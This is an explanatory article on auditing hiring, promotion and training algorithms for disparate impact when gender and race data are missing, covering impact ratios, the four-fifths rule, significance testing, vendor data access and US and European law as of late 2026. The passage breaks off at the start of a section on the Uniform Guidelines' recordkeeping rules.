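# Auditing hiring, promotion and training algorithms for disparate impact when gender and race data are missing

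## What a disparate impact audit measures and what data it needs

A disparate impact audit checks whether a selection practice that applies the same criteria to everyone leaves one gender or racial group worse off than another. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the practice selected, compares these rates, and tests whether chance could explain the gap. US employers have run this calculation on written tests since the 1970s, and they now run it on software that screens applicants, scores performance and forecasts careers. The calculation requires each person's gender or race, which personnel records often lack.

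### The systems and their outputs

Most of this software is trained on an employer's past records. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, gives a small example. An employer takes 100 current employees and records the education and experience each had when hired, along with their latest performance rating. It then fits a model that predicts the rating (the target, or label) from education and experience (the inputs). For a new applicant, the model returns a predicted rating. Commercial tools work the same way, sometimes with thousands of inputs.

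Hiring tools' outputs vary more than the method for auditing them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, surveys the tools stage by stage. Résumé screeners extract skills and work history from a CV and score the match with a job description. Assessment games produce competency scores, or a measure of how closely a candidate's play resembles that of current employees. Models for recorded video interviews use facial expression, sentence length and tone of voice to estimate personality and "hireability". A questionnaire can simply filter out people without a driving licence. After hiring, other tools estimate performance, assign training, draw up succession and promotion lists, and predict who will leave. Fabris and colleagues include these later tools in the hiring pipeline because ratings and length of service become the labels used to train the next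 screening model.

Before counting anything, the auditor has to decide which output to treat as selection. For a résumé screener, it is an invitation to the next stage, and for a training tool, a place on the course. Selection is harder to define for a tool that predicts who will leave, because a high score might lead to a retention bonus or a place on a layoff list. The definition therefore has to depend on what the employer does with the score.

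### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination based on five protected attributes: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and proving it usually requires showing intent. Disparate impact means that a practice that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group. Such a practice is unlawful if it is not job-related and necessary, or if the employer refuses a less harmful alternative.

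Disparate impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required new employees in all but its lowest-paying departments to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. As Scherer and colleagues recount, both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, but the appeals court found no racial purpose and therefore no violation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and found that neither requirement had been shown to relate to job performance.

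Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court set out the three steps these cases still follow. The plaintiff must first show that the practice selects people in a pattern significantly different from that of the applicant pool. The employer may then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", statutory wording quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in a dispute over a transit agency's cutoff score. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less exclusion.

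An audit of selection rates addresses only the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the gap is large, the employer must explain it, but the gap alone does not establish discrimination. In June 2026, the Department of Justice took the position that liability for effects alone, without regard to likely intent, is unconstitutional. Employers still remain liable under Title VII and under state and local law, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

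### From counts to an impact ratio

The auditor computes a selection rate for each group and then divides one rate by the other:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{people selected in the group}}{\text{people assessed in the group}}$$

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the comparison group}}$$

The comparison group is usually the one with the highest rate. Suppose a résumé screener advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

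That result just passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. If the screener had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and it would fail. Four federal agencies put the rule into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports the withdrawal of those guidelines. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the agencies wanted a practical way to decide where to focus enforcement effort. An employer whose test showed no adverse impact did not have to produce a study validating the test, so employers had a strong reason to want a ratio of at least 0.8.

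The ratio alone gives no indication of whether the gap is more than luck. To find out, the auditor supposes that men and women really had the same chance of selection. The best estimate of that shared chance is the pooled rate, 90 / 200 = 0.45. Under this supposition, the difference between two samples of 100 would scatter around zero with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.070$$

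The observed difference is 0.10, or 1.42 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16 times in 100. Courts tend to look for a probability below a conventional cutoff, such as 5 or 1 in 100. The data on these 200 applicants therefore do not demonstrate a disparity, but they do not rule one out.

The same two selection rates lead to very different conclusions depending on group size. The last column of the table gives the 95% interval, which is the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the counts.

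| People in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors | Probability of such a gap by chance | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 to 2.13 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.16 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 14.2 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With 10 people in each group, the ratio means almost nothing, and promotion rounds are often about this size. Nine places cannot be divided between two groups more evenly than five and four. One more woman selected would make the ratio 1.0, and one fewer would make it 0.6. For counts this small, an auditor would use Fisher's exact test, which works from the possible splits instead of an approximation. Here it gives a p-value of 1. With 10,000 people in each group, chance is no longer a serious explanation for the gap. The gap becomes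 statistically significant at the 5% level at roughly 190 people per group. But even the largest sample in the table leaves open whether the underlying ratio is a little above or a little below 0.8, so an auditor can be certain of a disparity and still be unable to say whether it falls below the four-fifths threshold.

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have flagged it for adverse impact against men. They rightly call the gap at the large firm clearly more meaningful, but the test above gives even that gap a p-value of about 0.10.

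In very large samples, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,850 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.97 and the probability of such a gap by chance is about 0.03. That gap is statistically significant but may not matter in practice. An auditor therefore needs both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it. Under the 1978 Guidelines, smaller differences could count as adverse impact if they were significant in both statistical and practical terms, and larger ones might not count if they were based on small numbers.

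Many tools return a score with no pass mark, so there are no selections to count. Auditors commonly treat everyone who scored above the median of the whole pool as selected. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly published bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, uses this method for scores. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82.

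Few employers interview half their applicants, however. Suppose the same employer interviews only the top 20, 14 men and 6 women. The rates are now 0.14 and 0.06, and the ratio is 0.43, although the scores have not changed. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could exploit this by choosing a cutoff at which the groups happen to have equal selection rates, while the ranking still favours one of them. The audit should use the employer's actual cutoff.

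### Objections to the four-fifths ratio

Raghavan and Kim criticize the four-fifths rule partly on legal grounds. It was never a rule of law, and federal courts have generally refused to make it one, so a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Software developers nevertheless adopted it as a legal test. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces how the rule entered popular fairness toolkits without the legal nuance. The documentation for Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, now discusses the rule as a very common misuse (*Common fairness metrics*).

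Another statistical objection, besides sample size, is that very selective practices fail the measure more easily because it is a ratio. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. A firm that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though it rejects 17 more Black applicants than white applicants in every hundred, compared with one more in every two hundred at the selective firm. Raghavan and Kim do not say which practice is worse, since that depends on the job and the procedure, but it is far from obvious that only the selective firm deserves scrutiny.

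The ratio also depends on the pool of people the model is tested on. A screener that selects men and women at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Before release, the vendor chooses the pool, so it can raise a group's selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data. It can also keep the test data small so that no difference reaches statistical significance. For some tools, it is unclear what the pool is. When software searches a jobs platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter, none of them has applied, so the denominator could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the qualifications, and each choice can give a different ratio.

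Equal selection rates don't show whether a tool picks people who can do the job, since a model that selects people at random passes every comparison of rates. Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison and add further checks before a tool goes into use: how accurate its predictions are overall, whether they are equally accurate for each group, and whether the same score goes with the same later outcome in each group. These added checks all require a record of each person's later outcome.

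### Equal opportunity and the need for a trustworthy outcome

The best known measure of this kind is equal opportunity, which requires equal selection rates among the qualified:

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified, woman}) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified, man})$$

The screener in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. Suppose that, by some later measure of performance, 60 of the men and 48 of the women were qualified, and that the screener advanced 45 of those men and 36 of those women. It then satisfies equal opportunity, because it advanced qualified men and qualified women at the same rate (45 / 60 = 36 / 48 = 0.75). An employer would cite this as evidence that the gap in overall rates reflects qualifications.

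The audit's result depends on how performance is measured. Suppose 60 women were qualified, but managers underrated 12 of them, so the records show only 48. If the screener advanced 36 of those 48 and none of the other 12, the recorded rate for qualified women is 36 / 48, or 0.75, the same as for men. The true rate is 36 / 60, or 0.6, so the biased ratings hide the whole disparity. Fabris and colleagues give reasons to expect errors in this direction. Stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees, and where a good personal relationship with a manager helps an employee's rating, groups with few managers tend to be at a disadvantage.

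Outcome data often do not exist for rejected applicants, because an employer never learns how they would have performed. In the example, the employer could find that 45 of the 50 men and 36 of the 40 women it hired were qualified, but it could not obtain the denominators, 60 and 48, which include qualified applicants it rejected. Before release, developers can use training data that contain an outcome for every person, but those people may differ from later applicants.

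The best argument for comparing selection rates, the cruder measure, is that the comparison uses no outcome data, so biased ratings cannot distort it. An auditor with group labels and decisions can always compute an impact ratio. Equal opportunity is worth reporting alongside that ratio only when there is good reason to trust the outcome data. Managers' ratings are weak evidence if the managers themselves are suspected of bias.

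### Why deleting gender and race does not help

A tool can produce a disparity without receiving anyone's gender or race. This happens whenever the groups differ in how often they meet a neutral criterion, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, and a model with many inputs has many such criteria.

A screener that passes only people with five unbroken years of employment can have a disparate impact without using gender. If 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women have such a record, the impact ratio is 0.75. In a learned model, combinations of inputs may also act as proxies, revealing an attribute that was deleted from the data. Fabris and colleagues give the examples of voice and appearance in a video, which can indicate gender, and names and spoken languages on a CV, which can indicate a migration background. If past ratings or promotions favoured men, a model trained to reproduce them will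 give weight to inputs that correlate with being a man.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure how much information about a protected attribute remains in the data after the attribute itself is deleted. They train a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining inputs and score how well it ranks people. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that deletion removed no information about the attribute. Training the second model requires knowing the protected attribute for at least a sample of people.

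The same researchers tested which flaws in training data do the most harm. Using seven datasets, they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Missing members mattered less than the field had assumed, while biased labels combined with proxies could be far more harmful. The datasets cover income, employment status, credit, crime and medical images, but not actual hiring decisions, so the size of the effect in a hiring tool is uncertain. The same mechanism can still operate in hiring, where a model trained on labels that underrate one group can use proxies to reproduce that bias without the group field.

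Deleting gender data also removes the information needed to check for disparate impact. In the unbroken-record example, an employer that drops gender from its files as well as from the model is left with a log of 140 passes and 60 rejections. Those totals are equally consistent with 80 men and 60 women passing and with 70 of each passing.

Employers can keep the use of protected attributes in a model separate from their use in an audit. Many developers avoid using these attributes as model inputs because they fear a claim of disparate treatment. Raghavan and Kim describe methods that use the attributes to choose among candidate models but not to make predictions. An audit file is even further removed from the predictions because it is used after the model has made its decisions.

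### Whether the law suits algorithms

Many legal scholars have doubted that disparate impact doctrine can handle algorithmic employment decisions. Pauline Kim called it "a poor fit" for them in 2017. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026), however, argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the doctrine suits algorithmic decisions better than human ones.

Kim and Eisler's argument starts from the consistency of models, which apply the same criteria to every résumé. A manager may judge the same résumé differently in the morning and the afternoon, which obscures any pattern in the results. Large language models add some randomness, but Kim and Eisler cite an experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which the racial and gender disparities held steady in aggregate.

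A plaintiff alleging disparate impact has to identify a particular employment practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had not done this, because thousands of managers had made the decisions using their own discretion. An algorithm is easier to identify because it is one specified process. In 2025, a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" common to everyone in the proposed group of claimants. An algorithm also makes it practical to search for a less harmful alternative, since an expert can remove an input, retrain the model and measure the difference.

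Kim and Eisler answer the complaint that these models are black boxes by arguing that human judgement is even more opaque, since it mixes mood, habit and office culture. The first step of a disparate impact case requires only the model's inputs and outputs. An employer that cannot explain its model will then struggle to show that the model is job-related.

This argument is persuasive for a tool that rejects people automatically. It is weaker where a recruiter treats the score as one consideration among several, or where several tools and people act in sequence, because the challenged practice then includes human discretion again. It is also weaker where the vendor retrains the model every month, because the model being challenged keeps changing.

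Kim and Eisler accept that few cases have succeeded, and they blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. The proposed remedies include requiring employers to report outcomes by protected group and giving regulators a right to obtain the aggregate figures. To produce the evidence, Kim and Eisler would "run the model on a population, disaggregate the outputs by race", and then apply a standard significance test. An employer that never recorded race can run the model but has no direct way to break down the outputs by race.

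## Finding out why gender and race are missing from the records

An auditor who finds the gender or race field blank should first find out why, because the reason determines which remedies can work. A questionnaire is sensible if nobody ever asked, and a waste of effort if the answers already sit in the HR department's files. There are five common causes:

- Nobody asked the question.
- People declined to answer it.
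- The answers sit in a separate system that the model team or vendor cannot open.
- Someone removed the fields before sharing the data.
- The data's owner refuses access for commercial reasons.

More than one of these can apply to the same file.

### How each cause appears in a dataset

The overall share of blanks is a poor guide to their cause. Blanks that fill a whole job, country, client or time period usually mean that nobody asked, while scattered blanks suggest that individuals declined to answer. Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 applications, 250 for each of four jobs, and gender is blank in 540 of them. The blanks include all 250 warehouse applications and all 250 customer service applications, but only 15 for the analyst job and 25 for the engineering job. The employer almost certainly left the question off the warehouse and customer service forms. The total could suggest that most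 applicants refused to answer, but among the 500 who saw the question, only 40, or 8%, left it blank.

Published totals rarely show why gender and race are missing. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, using data from pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Gender is missing for 52% of the applicants and race for 60%. Only 0.17% chose "Prefer not to say" for gender, but applicants could also decline by skipping the question. Pymetrics asked for these details on an exit screen if the employer allowed it. Country is missing for 54%, and few people have much reason to hide their country, so most of the blanks probably come from applicants who never saw the questions or skipped all of them. Race is harder to explain, because nearly 8% of applicants, at a minimum,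 have an entry for gender but none for race. A breakdown by employer would settle much of this, because an employer that switched the questions off should have no answers.

Some databases use one code for several causes of missing data. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) quotes a product manager at a social media company whose "unknown" gender category covers both users who never answered and users who explicitly refused. The difference matters because refusal may not be random. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people applying for jobs in a field dominated by the other sex may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination, which would make refusals most common in the jobs where an auditor most needs the data.

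If gender and race data are stored in a separate system, the model team's file will lack them, but someone in the organisation can produce a headcount by gender and race. Companies with at least 100 employees have reported such counts to the US government every year, as Bommasani and colleagues note. If a company of that size tells an auditor that it has no race data on its workforce, another department probably has the data. The reports cover employees, so they do not show whether the company has data on applicants. To link the data to the model team's file, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in both systems, such as an employee number.

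The column is also absent for everyone if someone removed it before sharing the data. In that case, the original application form still has the question, or an older export still has the field. Whoever removed gender and race has often removed names and addresses too, which rules out estimating race from them. For example, the pymetrics researchers received anonymous candidate numbers without names, and the company required that nobody re-identify the candidates, so the researchers could not have used names to estimate race for the missing 60%.

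A commercial refusal may leave the auditor with no file at all, or with summary percentages that the auditor cannot recalculate.

### What practitioners report

The older interview studies were done before New York City's Local Law 144, when few companies had any duty to audit. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 companies and ran an anonymous survey of 267. Many interviewees could get demographic information only for a region or an organisation, if at all, while most auditing methods need it for each person. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual data would be very or extremely useful. One interviewee's team, which worked on automated hiring, had built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses.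 The tool was buggy, and the team decided not to use it.

Coarse demographic data can also mislead. One interviewee knew a school's demographics but could not tell whether only its gifted students used the product. Similarly, the demographics of an employer's whole workforce don't show who applied for one job.

Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all said getting demographic data was a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age, but race was rare outside employment, healthcare and some financial services. Outside consultants and vendors that sell to other businesses generally saw very little sensitive data. Some had to build models or give advice without seeing any of the client's data.

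Only five of the 38 worked in hiring or HR, and they described better access to demographic data than the others. In the US, they could often get the gender and race categories used in government reporting, which allowed them to check the four-fifths rule. Five people are too few to establish what is normal in the industry, but their account is a reason to press a US hiring vendor that claims to have no race data, because the vendor may well hold a test set that a client supplied. Such a set is typically used for checks before release, so it may not cover the applicants whom the tool later assessed.

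The same interviews suggest that companies often leave out questions about gender and race deliberately. In less regulated industries, companies feared that finding a disparity without a plan to fix it would expose them to lawsuits, and many found it easier not to collect the data. An auditor at such a company needs the agreement of management and its lawyers before any statistical method is useful. Interviewees in finance described another deliberate arrangement, in which engineers never see anyone's race and compliance teams test the finished models for discrimination and send back those that fail. Merging the compliance team's data with the engineers' would remove this safeguard, but the auditor can ask the compliance team for its test results instead.

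Interviewees in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) also complained of restricted access, and one put the visibility of data from organisations such as banks at 40%. There is little evidence from people who audit hiring tools professionally. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about bias audits in New York City, and could identify only around 20 employers there that had completed and published an audit. Interview studies also tend to attract people who already care about fairness, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge of their own sample, so companies where nobody has tried to get the data are probably underrepresented.

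### How vendors and employers divide the data

When an employer buys a screening tool, neither the employer nor the vendor usually has everything an audit needs. The employer holds the applications, the hiring decisions and perhaps the answers about gender and race. The vendor holds the model, its inputs and the scores. A job platform may hold more applicant data. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, review the research and regulation on this division. They observe that Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, so a vendor can cite trade secrets and decline to take part in an audit. Platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed have no obligation to share the applicant data they control. Employers often receive only a high-level summary of a tool they are legally liable for.

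Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even with full cooperation, no single party can see enough to audit the whole system. Their argument is persuasive when the goal is to explain a disparity, since a résumé parser, a ranking model and an employer's cutoff may all contribute to it. Measuring the disparity requires much less information. If the employer lists each applicant's number and gender, and the vendor lists the same numbers with "advanced" or "rejected", someone can join the two lists and compute an impact ratio. Neither list contains the model's code or weights, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the model's decisions, though it is a reasonable one for withholding the model itself. A vendor may have other reasons to refuse, such as a contract that limits how it may use a client's data.

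The pymetrics agreement, which Bommasani and colleagues print in full, is an example of what a vendor may ask for in return for access. The university could use the data for only one research project, could not share them without written consent, and had to delete them within 24 hours of the end of the agreement's term. The company received drafts 30 days before publication and could have its confidential information removed, but it could not veto findings. If findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the publication mention that effort. These terms are fairly generous, but the researchers' access ended in December 2025, so nobody outside the company can now rerun the analysis without its permission.

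Even an auditor hired by the vendor may lack the information needed to assess bias. HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced that independent auditors had found no bias risks in its products. In Quartz's *While the law aims for transparency*, a critic of the company says the audit reported only that the auditors lacked the information to decide. That is one side's reading, but an auditor should always check whether a report of "no bias found" was based on enough information to detect bias.

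### What 18 vendors disclosed

Outsiders without access can still read what vendors publish. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues did this systematically in April 2019 for *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019). They began with 322 recruitment companies and narrowed these to the 45 that had English-language websites and offered assessments at the screening stage. They then excluded 22 that did not clearly use prediction or offer an explicit assessment, and five that disclosed too little to classify. For the remaining 18, they followed every internal link, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. They did not request sales demonstrations, because they wanted to know what was public.

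Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, though often only the bias of human recruiters. Seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. Eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. The websites also described a common method of correction, in which a vendor builds a model, tests it for adverse impact, removes or gives less weight to inputs that correlate strongly with a protected attribute, and tests again before release. A vendor that really does this must have group labels for the people in its test data, so an auditor can ask where those labels came from.

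The public statements could not show whether any particular model had a disparate impact, or whether a vendor did more in private than it advertised. They also contained little information about whether the assessments predicted job performance. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites later research that found gaps between vendors' claims about discrimination and the evidence they offered.

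Pymetrics was one of the three vendors that mentioned the four-fifths rule, and it gave a detailed account of how it removed bias. Seven years later, Bommasani and colleagues could compare that account with the tool's decisions. Every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8 across all positions combined, but 82 of the 772 individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, which no one could have discovered from the company's website. Pymetrics may have followed the process it described and still produced these disparities, since a model that passes on test data may still fail on the people who apply.

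### Whether to collect the data at all

There are serious reasons not to collect data on gender and race. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021), a white paper based on workshops, expert conversations and earlier research, sets out many of them.

If an organisation records a person's race, others can discover it and use it against that person. Removing names gives limited protection, particularly to members of small groups. If a department has one Black woman, a table of performance ratings by department, race and gender reveals her rating. Organisations also find new uses for data. The US government developed a risk assessment tool called PATTERN to guide rehabilitation programmes for prisoners, and in March 2020 it directed prison officials to use it in choosing whom to move to home confinement. An employee who answers a diversity survey might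 reasonably fear that the answer will end up in a promotion model. Some practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed shared that concern about their own companies.

Categories can also misdescribe people. One HR product manager complained of having six boxes for race and two for gender. Broad categories may hide the people who are worst off, as when Hmong Americans are counted only as Asian, but finer categories produce groups too small to test. An employer that guesses race or gender instead of asking may also assign people identities they reject.

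People may also bear all these risks and gain nothing. An employer can count its Black applicants, find that its tool rejects them more often, and keep using the tool. Partnership on AI stresses that being visible to an institution does not commit it to act, and that authorities have often used information about marginalised groups to justify more surveillance of them. Someone who knows this history has good reason to leave the form blank.

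One argument for collecting data on gender and race is that harm stays unproved if nobody measures it. Partnership on AI describes the usual result as a cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose an egregious failure, and the company redesigns the system, while subtler discrimination goes unnoticed. The disparities at pymetrics came to light only because 40% of applicants had reported their race. The researchers worry that their findings will make companies less willing to collect or share such data, which would protect the companies rather than the applicants.

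On balance, the case for collecting gender and race data is strong where someone is obliged to act on the result. Separate storage, narrow permissions and a deletion date can reduce the risks of breach and misuse, and letting people describe themselves reduces misclassification. These measures do not resolve the complaint that people are counted without benefiting, because whether they benefit depends on what the employer does afterwards. Andrus and colleagues sensibly recommend that, before collecting data, an organisation settle its goal and give a team the power to pursue it. Fear of liability is a different kind of objection because it concerns the employer's interests, not those of the people in the data.

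An audit does not always need new personal data. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) lists alternatives such as linking existing datasets, testing with artificial data and interviewing the people affected. She warns against treating missing data as either an insurmountable barrier or permission to collect everything.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

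The auditor can ask the questions below of whoever holds the data. Two of the remedies use constructed applicants, meaning invented or altered applications that differ only in a signal of gender or race.

| Cause | Question to ask | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | Which forms included the question, and from what date? | Ask current staff and future applicants. For past applicants, estimate group membership from names and addresses where the law allows, or test the tool with constructed applicants. |
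| People declined | Does the file distinguish a refusal from a skipped question? | Report the selection rate of the unknown group, and calculate the lowest and highest disparity that the missing answers allow. Consider asking again with a clearer explanation of the purpose. |
| The answers sit in a separate system | Who can produce a headcount by gender and race, and which identifier links the records? | Have the team that holds the answers, or a trusted outsider, join the records and release only the counts. |
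| Someone removed the fields | Who keeps the original file? | Ask the owner to restore the fields under access controls, or to run the auditor's calculation on the original. Synthetic records can help the auditor prepare that calculation. |
| The owner refuses access | Does the secrecy cover the model, the individual decisions or the totals? | Request decisions without the model, and negotiate terms for access. If the tool accepts outside applications, test it with constructed applicants. Otherwise, only a regulator or court may be able to obtain the data. |

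## Checking what the law lets an auditor collect, infer and share

Once an auditor knows why gender and race are missing, they need to find out which remedies are lawful. These vary by country and often by attribute, since European law protects data on ethnic origin far more strictly than data on gender. The table shows the law as of mid-December 2026 on four questions about the employer.

| | May it ask? | May it infer? | May it pass the data to an auditor? | Must it keep or report the data? |
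|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if answers are voluntary and decision makers do not see them | No general federal ban, but some state and city limits | Usually, subject to contracts and state privacy law | Federal workforce reports are ending. Federal applicant records remain for now, and some states have their own rules |
| European Union | Gender yes, with a legal basis. Ethnic origin only under an exception | Inferred ethnicity needs the same exception | Yes, under a data processing contract, but the AI Act's permission is narrower | Gender pay reports from 2027. No general duty on ethnicity |
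| United Kingdom | Yes, for equality monitoring | Under the same condition, if accurate enough | Yes, under a data processing contract | Gender pay gaps at large employers. No general duty on ethnicity |
| France | Gender yes. Race or ethnicity generally no | Inference does not avoid the restriction | Gender yes, under EU rules | Gender equality figures only |

### Asking, inferring and sharing in the United States

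Title VII does not forbid employers from asking applicants or staff for their race and sex. But if a hiring manager has seen the answers, a rejected applicant can argue that the manager used them. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, therefore advises its members to invite applicants to report their race and sex when they apply, to store the answers apart from the applications, and to keep them out of hiring decisions. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, would restrict access further. She argues that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' gender and race, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). An outside auditor who works under the lawyers' direction can probably meet that standard, but a model team whose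 training file includes race cannot.

No general federal law prohibits employers from inferring race or sex for an audit. The government's 1966 instructions for workforce reports told employers to classify people by visual observation and discouraged asking them directly. Observation remained the preferred method until 2005, when the EEOC began to prefer self-identification.

State and city rules can be stricter. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes in hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The ban is aimed at those decisions, not at audits that estimate race from addresses, but the employer's lawyers should confirm that reading before anyone runs the estimate. Illinois also requires consent before a company scans face geometry, so guessing race from interview videos is a poor idea there. New York City does not accept inferred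 gender or race in a Local Law 144 audit.

Sharing the data with an auditor is governed mostly by contract. California is the main exception, because its consumer privacy law covers employees and applicants and treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive information. An employer subject to that law needs a written contract that allows the auditor to use the data only for the audit.

### The end of EEO-1 reporting

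The best-known federal record of workers' race and sex is the EEO-1, an annual report that the EEOC introduced in 1966. Private employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, counted their employees by sex, race and job category and sent the totals to the government. Related forms, numbered EEO-2 to EEO-6, covered apprenticeship programmes, unions, state and local governments, schools and universities.

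In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending all six reports and the duty to keep the records needed to complete them. In a press release, the EEOC (2026) put the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year. Most commenters at the public hearing in August opposed the plan, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rolling Back Certain Workforce Data Requirements, but Employer Obligations Remain* (2026). On 8 December, the commission voted 2–1 to finalise the proposal.

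Lucas's case against the reports is mainly constitutional. US courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The EEOC reasons that the government is classifying people by race when it compels employers to sort their workers that way. Title VII lets the agency demand records relevant to whether an employer broke the law, but in any given year most of the employers that file have no charge against them. The EEOC therefore argues that collecting figures from all of them is not narrowly tailored, while requesting them from one employer during an investigation is. It also worries that employers who expect an imbalance to attract investigators will correct it by favouring some groups over others, which is unlawful.

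The constitutional argument is weakest at its first step, because counting people by race does not give anyone a job or take one away. In *Parents Involved v. Seattle* (2007), which the EEOC cites in its support, Justice Kennedy's concurrence listed tracking statistics by race among measures that were unlikely to require strict scrutiny, because they do not lead to different treatment. The EEOC also worded its claim cautiously. Its July proposal called the reports "potentially unconstitutional", and at the December meeting Lucas said that they at least raised serious constitutional concerns. The argument concerns what the government may compel, so it does not prevent a private employer from collecting the same data voluntarily.

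Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, cast the dissenting vote. She argued that the reports help investigators decide whether one worker's complaint is part of a wider pattern. In WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), she cited a suit, settled by the EEOC in April, that accused a waste management company of routinely rejecting qualified women as drivers. EEO-1 data had shown that the company, which had roughly 50 employees, employed only one woman over four years. Lucas replies that the agency can still demand such figures during an investigation. This answer is less convincing for automated hiring than for most other practices, because an investigation normally starts with a complaint and applicants often do not know that an algorithm rejected them.

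The change has a limited effect on an auditor, because EEO-1 reports never covered applicants. But the auditor loses an official headcount to compare with a sample, and the employer has one less reason to keep its workforce data complete.

Many employers will probably keep those data anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the EEOC that many companies plan to keep collecting the information to help them comply with discrimination law, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026). The Chamber also represents employers who disliked the form, but its forecast is plausible because an employer accused of discrimination will need its own figures.

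### The Uniform Guidelines and their recordkeeping rules

On the same day, in a separate vote, the EEOC voted to rescind the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines had two parts, which are being handled separately.

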